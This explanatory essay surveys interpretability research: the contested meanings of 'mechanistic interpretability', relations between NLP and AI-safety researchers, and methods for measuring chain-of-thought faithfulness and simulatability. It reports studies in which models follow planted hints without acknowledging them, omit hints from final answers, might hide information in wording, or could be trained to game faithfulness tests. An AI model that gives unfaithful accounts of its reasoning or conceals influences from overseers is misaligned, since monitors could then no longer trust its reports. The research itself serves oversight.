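Most explicit definitions of mechanistic interpretability describe it as working out how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers also use the term for any study of a model's internals, for the work of one particular community, or for interpretability in general. In 2024 the language researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Biologists also use "gene" in different senses, but rarely to show which group they belong to.

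In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four senses of the term and trace how they arose. Both came to interpretability from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Their history is therefore written from the NLP side of the divide, although they discussed it with leading people on the other side.

### One probe and four senses

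Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She gives it thousands of sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and records its activations at the word "cabinet". She then trains a probe, a small program, to predict the subject's number from those activations. If the probe is usually right about new sentences, the activations contain that information. Whether her experiment counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on which sense of the term is used.

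| Sense | What it covers | Does the grammar probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the model that lead from input to output | No, because the model might never use the information |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes the model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if she belongs to it |
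| Broad cultural | Any work on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

To satisfy the narrow technical sense, she would have to intervene on the model, for example by removing the information about grammatical number from the activations and seeing whether the model starts to write "is" instead of "are". NLP researchers had begun using interventions to check probes by 2018.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the mechanistic community's own early work. The community's best-known discovery is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying what came next. The induction head explains one step, but not how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

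The probe counts as mechanistic in both broad senses. A simpler experiment that only measured how often the model wrote "are" correctly would count only in the broad cultural sense, because the researcher would not have looked inside the model.

The narrow cultural sense is odd because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by how its lead authors entered the field. Two people could therefore run the same code on the same model, and only the one who came from AI safety would be doing mechanistic interpretability.

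### How two communities came to study the same models

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distance his work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. Machine learning was then mostly image recognition, and most interpretability work consisted of making these maps, which many researchers distrusted. Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and he wanted such people to reconsider his approach.

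Olah's group looked for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task. A circuit is "faithful", in another sense of that word, if it closely reproduces the full model's performance. In 2021, members of the group who had moved to the AI company Anthropic turned from images to language. They compared their work to reconstructing a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs.

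This was new in image recognition, but NLP researchers had been analysing the insides of language models since at least 2016. They had used probes, studied single neurons, and argued at length about whether a model's attention patterns explain its answers. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, gave interpretability its own track.

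Most of the newcomers did not know this literature. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they thought that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong and similar forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems.

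Some safety researchers saw no need to publish in the usual places. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* lists the reasons they gave the computer scientist David Krueger, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The article appeared in Transformer, an AI news outlet whose main funder also supports much AI safety research. Saphra told Transformer that academics, for their part, had regarded people worried about AI catastrophe much as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

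The two communities were now studying the same models with similar methods, but they exchanged too little to form a trading zone. It also became hard to say how their work differed. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and "research taste".

Activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes, illustrates the difficulty. In his guide, Nanda classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper to which he credited it. NLP researchers had already used it on neural networks in 2020, in one case under the name "causal mediation analysis". A newcomer could easily take the two names for two techniques, an error known as the jangle fallacy. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic" to exclude saliency maps, but related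 methods later became part of the mechanistic toolkit as well.

### What the label gained and what it cost

The label helped the newer community recruit. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked people about to start doctorates what excited them most, and the answer was "overwhelmingly" mechanistic interpretability. Charities concerned about AI risk gave millions of dollars in grants. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a training programme through which many newcomers enter the field, rose about twentyfold in three years, though MATS also covers other kinds of safety research.

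Many NLP researchers began to use the label "mechanistic" themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The term acquired its broad cultural sense as these researchers adopted it.

Uneven use of the term also makes the field's growth hard to measure. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers across three venues in 2025, after growing 3.7-fold. Some of that growth may be old work under a new name. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) found that database searches for the phrase miss relevant papers that don't use it, as well as work published only on blogs. The searches also return unrelated work from other sciences.

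The main problem was that researchers repeated earlier work. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one prominent paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

It is probably worse to forget old failures than to rediscover old successes. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from a trained model's. A grammar probe that does this may have learned to solve the problem itself, so its success is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on a random network and comparing the results. Reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start in 2021 or 2022, and someone who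 read only those papers could easily skip the comparison.

Nobody seems to have counted how many projects the two communities duplicated, and much of the evidence for duplication is social media posts by annoyed NLP researchers. Some of the later work also improved on what it repeated. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that mechanistic researchers who studied attention tested their claims by intervention more often than their predecessors had.

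### How far the two communities have come together

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveys the field's unsolved problems. According to its LessWrong announcement, the paper has about 30 authors from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Northeastern University. It defines "mechanistic" in a technical sense, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. It credits probes to NLP and treats what a probe finds as a correlation, so by its standard the grammar probe alone would not show a mechanism.

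This is good evidence that the newer community now reads the older one's work. It is weaker evidence that the two have merged, because many of the 18 organisations are AI companies or safety non-profits, and the authors' backgrounds are less varied than a reader might assume from the number.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, has a better mix of contributors, including Saphra and other researchers with roots in NLP, such as Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad, as well as people from the safety community. They write that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term", and they begin the field's history decades before anyone used it. Even so, their overview of interpretability lists probing separately from mechanistic methods, although a later chapter on understanding a model's internal representations covers it at length.

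Attempts to settle the definition have had less success. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that an explanation must, among other things, be causal and open to disproof. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Interpretability researchers can manage without an agreed definition of "mechanistic" because they know what their own experiments involved. Readers from other fields lack that knowledge. If a developer offers "mechanistic evidence" that a model is safe, a regulator should ask whether anyone intervened on the mechanism or only found a correlation.

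The communities could also separate again if funding or research interests shift. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that safety researchers might lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and that their funding would leave with them. The publication Transformer later reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area.

### The wider divide between AI safety and AI ethics

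AI safety researchers have a longer-running dispute with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label data. Both groups want AI to be "aligned" with human values. In safety research, that usually means making a system pursue the objective its designers intended. Ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values the objective represents. Some also accuse safety researchers of drawing money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers, in turn, find ethics recommendations too vague to build into a system.

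The safety–ethics divide is different from the one between efficiency, interpretability and safety researchers. Those three groups want different things from a model's written reasoning, but their work doesn't require them to disagree about politics or about which harms matter most. A measurement of the safety–ethics divide is therefore weak evidence of how far apart these three groups are.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) made such a measurement using 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded those that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the 609 that matched both counted as mixed. They classified authors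 by their papers in the same way and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields counts in each group's figure but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, these rates imply about 36 between the fields and 77 between two ethics researchers. That makes 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, within a single field.

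The 83.1% describes only how specialists work with other specialists, because the sum works only if it excludes every collaboration involving a mixed author. Mixed authors made up 51% of the people in the network. The effect is still large, since two groups of these sizes would reach only about 50% if their members chose partners at random. The 51% doesn't show that half the field does both kinds of research, because a single stray keyword could cause an author to be classified as mixed.

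Roytburg and Miller also claim that the link between the two fields depends on a few well-connected authors. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then compared the results with the same network after randomly shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
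| Chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs that five or fewer links connect | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows hardly differ between the columns. Most chains run through a few prolific people because co-author networks in any field have such people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains passing through the top 1% fell to zero, but it also did with shuffled labels. The third row is better evidence of separation, though not of a simple split between the two groups. Five links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and ethics researchers were slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to each other.

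The data cover only conference papers, not the blogs and preprints where much safety research appears, and co-authorship does not show who reads whom. The list of safety keywords also includes "interpretability" and "explainability", so an NLP researcher who had never thought about AI safety could count as a safety specialist. The network therefore cannot show how interpretability and safety researchers relate to each other.

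### Shared problems instead of shared worldviews

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that the two fields should look for problems they have in common without trying to reconcile their philosophies. They contrast this with attacking the other side, ignoring it, or attending the same conferences while talking past each other. They hope that joint work will eventually connect the communities.

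They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers to find candidates, and one researcher labelled each paper by the risks and remedies in its title and abstract. Both fields worry about unreliable benchmarks, malicious use, weak governance and systems that nobody can explain, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Some methods had barely spread from one field to the other. Safety researchers almost never involved affected people in designing a study, and only safety researchers monitored chains of thought.

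The proposal resembles a trading zone, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields write about similar topics, which does not show that either needs the other's results. The history of "mechanistic" is a reason for caution, because NLP and mechanistic researchers spent several years repeating each other's work even though they studied the same problem in the same models with nearly the same methods.

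Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to make it misbehave and treats different groups of people fairly. Such a joint test would be harder to ignore than a common topic. If a safety researcher's method made a model more resistant but less fair, the model would fail, and the researcher would have a practical reason to read the ethics literature.

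## Faithfulness: from explanations of predictions to written reasoning

Researchers call at least four kinds of things faithful: a summary of a document, an explanation of a prediction, a circuit inside a model, and a chain of thought. Each is faithful if it is true to something else, but that something varies, as does the difficulty of checking. A chain of thought is the hardest to check because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer.

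### Faithful to what?

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by four programs and a journalist. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London. One program garbled it by calling his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article didn't give the year, so that detail was factual but unfaithful. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. The annotators may have disagreed about particular phrases, but they could check each summary directly against its article.

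Nobody can read the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation of the prediction as faithful if it accurately represents that process. The paper separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding reason, may rely on that reason even though it had nothing to do with the prediction.

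Plausible explanations can even help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that supposedly highlights the words that determined its answer, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the program works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement of explanations, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

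Without human judges, researchers have to rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests of the time, and they did not endorse all of them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

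The first is doubtful as a general rule, since two students can get every sum right by different methods. Erasure tests, like the one in which Afolabi and colleagues blanked out parts of exam questions, rely on the third. It fails when two words matter only in combination, as "not" and "good" do in a film review.

Faithfulness in the circuit sense is easier to measure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that 26 attention heads, components that move information between words, were responsible for most of this behavior. To check this, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who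 was who. A circuit is faithful if, with these replacements made, it performs the task as well as the intact model.

Wang and colleagues added two criteria because faithfulness alone was too easy to satisfy. A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the right name only when researchers disable the usual ones, so a circuit without the backups can match the model's performance and still be incomplete. A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the sentences used to test it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three.

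| What is faithful | What it has to be true to | How researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | The source document | They read both texts |
| An explanation of a prediction | The model's reasoning process | They test for effects that a true explanation should have |
| A circuit | The whole model's performance on a task | They disable everything else and compare |
| A chain of thought | Whatever produced the answer | They change the input, the text or the model and watch the answer |

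If a circuit researcher and a chain-of-thought researcher each report 80% faithfulness, they have measured different things, and anyone who compares the figures commits the jingle fallacy. The chain-of-thought sense also covers two properties. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests of disclosure, meaning whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, from tests of dependence, meaning whether the answer relies on the text.

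### Insert a hint and see whether the model admits it

The hint test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures disclosure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of it in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and this procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
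3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a statement that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and a claim that someone had broken into the answer key. The five hints made up of added text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each model acknowledged the hint, and the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

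Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. A model's overall faithfulness rate therefore depends on the mix of hints, and it also depends on their wording. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young later got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

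That last factor mattered a great deal. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search and sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

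| Cases | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Professor hint only | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the search and panel, and seventh according to Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth according to the search and panel, and third according to Claude.

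The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. A phrase search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Young told Claude to count only cases where the answer depended on it. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours option D, works through the problem, and settles on D. It has mentioned the hint but has not said that its answer depended on it. For the professor hint, the search and panel counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude did not, and Claude counted only 2 that they did not.

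The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, little more than chance would produce. The first method answered "faithful" 97.3% of the time and the second 53.9%, so two judges answering at random at those rates would agree on 53.7% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieve. Here it is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

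Unstable scores can make two tests of self-control disagree, but they would not produce a split of 883 to 2. Young's conclusion that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model goes further than the evidence, because "does the text mention the hint?" and "does the text present the hint as a reason?" might each have a stable answer. But nobody labelled the cases by hand, so we can't tell from the data which method was more accurate on the question it was meant to answer.

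Results also depend on whether researchers check the chain of thought or the final answer. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one option, so they had little reason to explain their choice in the reply. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

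Fu and colleagues note that in tests of this kind, a switch to the hinted option doesn't prove that the hint caused it. Suppose a model picks D in 20% of runs without a hint and in 50% of runs with a hint toward D. Up to two in five of the D answers in the hinted runs might have occurred anyway. In those runs, the hint didn't change the answer, so a chain of thought that didn't mention it left out nothing that did. Young made such chance switches less likely by using settings that keep a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

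### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes a more basic objection. Any short text about a vast calculation has to leave things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since the reasons it does give can still be right.

The researchers reasoned that if models omit a hint because they are compressing their reasoning, the hint should eventually appear when a model answers the same question many times. For a hint from a professor, the chance that Google's small Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts was close to 0.9. For two small Llama models, the chance was below 0.5. When they put the hint in hidden formatting or marked the suggested option with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

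The 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks, because someone overseeing an AI system normally has only one chain of thought to read. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts at each question would have a probability of 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. It is still worth distinguishing incomplete accounts from unfaithful ones, because the remedies differ. Asking for more detail might fix an incomplete account, but if the model gives false reasons, more detail would only make those reasons more convincing.

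Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the reader needs. In the medical example, the brief model's clinical reasons for cyproheptadine may have played a part in its calculation, but a doctor would want to know about the omitted hint more than about anything the model included.

### Edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes

Dependence tests change the chain of thought without changing the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed the standard set of these tests for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

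| Test | What researchers do to the text | What should happen if it is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off partway and ask for the answer | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |

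Paraphrasing is the exception because it tests for a hidden code. If a model stored information in its choice of words, rewording the reasoning would destroy that information and might change the answer. Lanham and colleagues saw no sign that such a code contributed much to the accuracy of the models they tested in 2023.

Researchers soon used these tests to compare ways of reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models split a question into smaller ones and answer those first. The models then changed their final answer much more often when someone corrupted the reasoning, which the researchers took as a sign that the models relied on it more. Newer versions of the tests track how far the probability of the original answer falls, since it can drop a long way before the answer changes.

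A chain of thought can pass a dependence test but fail a disclosure test. Suppose researchers replaced the argument for cyproheptadine with dots and the model went back to dantrolene. This would show that the answer depended on the argument, so the text would count as faithful by the first test even though it never mentioned the hint. The hint could have shaped the argument, which then led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this in small models, where chains of thought that did not mention a hint still carried part of its influence.

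The reverse can also happen. A model that can recall the capital of France will answer "Paris" whether or not it first writes an accurate account of how it reaches that answer. Cutting any part of the account leaves the answer unchanged, so the tests classify the account as unfaithful when it is merely unnecessary. A model may also change its answer because half a sentence or a row of dots disrupts its processing, which reveals little about how it uses normal text.

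Martin Tutek and colleagues developed a newer test that changes the model instead of the text. They train the model to forget the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. This gets closer to the model's internal computation, but it can only test knowledge that the chain of thought mentions.

Zaman and Srivastava used both kinds of test on chains of thought that had failed a hint test. In many settings, more than 20% passed the filler test, and in one setting 60% did. For the smaller Llama model, at least half of those they could check by unlearning passed that test. The two results come from nearly opposite cases, because a text passes the filler test only if the model changes its answer without it, whereas the unlearning test applies only if the answer stays the same without it. If passing either test is enough, it is not surprising that many chains of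 thought pass.

### Simulatability: can a reader predict the model?

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. If a model's explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, a reader should be able to guess the model's diagnosis for a similar but much younger patient.

Researchers used simulatability long before reasoning models existed, often with people as the observers. Their work showed that simulatability and plausibility can differ. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but the convincing ones were no better for predicting what the model would do. People can also predict a model correctly from their own knowledge of the world, without using the explanation.

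Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with the second problem by measuring predictions with and without the explanation. A second AI model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer, and a related question. It guesses how the first model will answer the related question. Then it reads the first model's explanation and guesses again. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

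NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. The same gain from 0.90 to 0.99 would give an NSG of 0.90. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

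The formula assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which is false when the model is inconsistent. In an example from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a model answers A to a question 60% of the time. Nobody can predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 88% of the time on average. The best possible predictor then scores 0.88, and if accuracy without explanations is 0.70, NSG cannot exceed (0.88 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 0.60. A measured score of 0.30 would be half the achievable maximum. Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling for two models by asking each question repeatedly. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% with a ceiling of 77.8%, and Gemma-3-27B scored 34.9% with a ceiling of 91.0%.

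A low score can mean that a model's explanations are poor or that its behavior is inconsistent. The difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict the model, but someone who wants to know whether the explanation of a particular answer was true needs to separate the two.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features, such as two patients of different ages. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Results were similar when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. The average score across models was highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

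One failure involved a dilemma in which a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the "principle of not taking active measures", but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted the model's choice incorrectly after reading the explanation.

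A plausible explanation might improve predictions no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
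| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations scored higher than outsiders' explanations in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from another company's model, which has no access to the reasoning it is explaining, scored 88% to 95% as high. Most of what NSG measured here was therefore the value of a sensible explanation for why any model might give that answer, which is closer to plausibility than the word "faithfulness" suggests.

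Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests will stop working because hints no longer sway better models. So far, blunt hints still do. The commercial models given the medical exam questions usually followed a wrong hint, and the hints in *Lie to Me* changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

### Testing the tests

The best way to check these tests would be to run them on cases where someone already knows the answer. Such cases are hard to find because, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) puts it, there is "no gold metric" for chain-of-thought faithfulness without a ground truth for the model's reasoning.

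One way around this is to give a model a known reason for its answer. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), researchers gave one copy of a model the false belief that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false belief that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful to the first copy but not to the second. For the first copy, a good test should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one.

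The researchers repeated this with about a thousand questions in most tasks and measured how often each test ranked the faithful explanation higher. Guessing would give 0.50. These are some of the results for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
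| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

No test was reliably better than chance on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. The filler-token test did well on facts with Qwen, but with Gemma it ranked the wrong explanation higher nearly three times out of four. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no test was reliably better than guessing. Simulatability scored close to zero everywhere, mostly because the version used here gave yes-or-no results, so the two explanations usually tied, and a tie counted as a failure.

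The ground truth was also imperfect. In the main experiments, the researchers changed a model's belief by stating the new fact in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. A separate check suggested that the false beliefs had taken hold well for simple facts but poorly for analogies, so a bad score on analogies may be due to the experimental setup. The explanations were also short, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words. Still, the facts task was about as easy as such a task can be, and three of the four editing tests did worse than chance on it with Gemma.

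Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used training to check whether different tests of faithfulness agree. If several tests measure one property, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the rest. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring. When they trained on one editing test and measured another, scores improved in 45 of 72 combinations on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. This is more than the half expected by chance, but not enough to treat the tests as interchangeable.

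Training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving scores on the other tests in 24 of 30 cases for science and 23 of 25 for logic. The unlearning test is therefore the better target for a developer who has to choose one, although all three models in the study were small. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how researchers decide whether a model has acknowledged the hint.

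Newer tests have the same problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes several measures and checks whether they rank two models in the same order as a hint test does. Some did, but one ranked them in the opposite order. Even agreement would be weak support for a measure, because hint tests are themselves disputed.

Another approach is to compare automatic tests with human judgments. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) does this for eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automatic detection fails where models give wrong answers. Those cases matter most because they make up 69% of the chains of thought that people had marked as unfaithful (233 of 340). Jacovi and Goldberg's old objection applies here. People can see whether an argument is bad but not whether the model used it, and they may label reasoning as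 unfaithful because it is bad. When an automatic test disagrees with the human labels, the labels may be wrong.

### How much use is an imperfect test?

Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated some of this in 2020. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn," because any explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where it fails. They wanted researchers to stop proving that one method after another fell short, and instead measure whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input.

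Many researchers now take a similar position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless someone verifies it, but they want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recommends treating the tests as a family that measures different aspects of faithfulness.

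This is reasonable as long as each facet has its own name. One clear case in a hint test is enough to show that a model's reasoning sometimes leaves out what decided the answer. But the test cannot show that a model whose reasoning mentions the hints also mentions everything else that affects its answers. An editing test can show that an answer relies on the text, and NSG can show that explanations improve predictions on average. None of these results justifies calling a model "75% faithful".

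The tests are most useful for comparing two versions of the same model with the same hints and the same judge. If the rate of acknowledgement falls from 80% to 40%, the developer should find out what changed. The comparison becomes less informative once developers train models to pass the tests. Zaman and Srivastava worry that hint tests could encourage companies to train for mentioning hints instead of accurate reasoning. A model that learned to say "the professor's view influenced me" in every answer would score perfectly on many versions of the test.

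A hospital's auditor could insert the kinds of remark found in real medical notes and count how often they change a recommendation without appearing in the reasoning. She might not need a general score such as NSG. An NSG of 0.30 would help her less, because an average over thousands of patients does not identify which explanations are among the 5 to 15% that would mislead every reader.

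## Monitorability: whether an overseer can detect a behaviour

Monitorability is a more modest aim than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only enough evidence to detect a specified behaviour. It is also easier to measure, because experimenters can plant a behaviour and count how often the monitor detects it. But the count depends on which monitor is used and what it is allowed to read, and organisations that use the term "monitorability" disagree about both.

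### An older meaning in software verification

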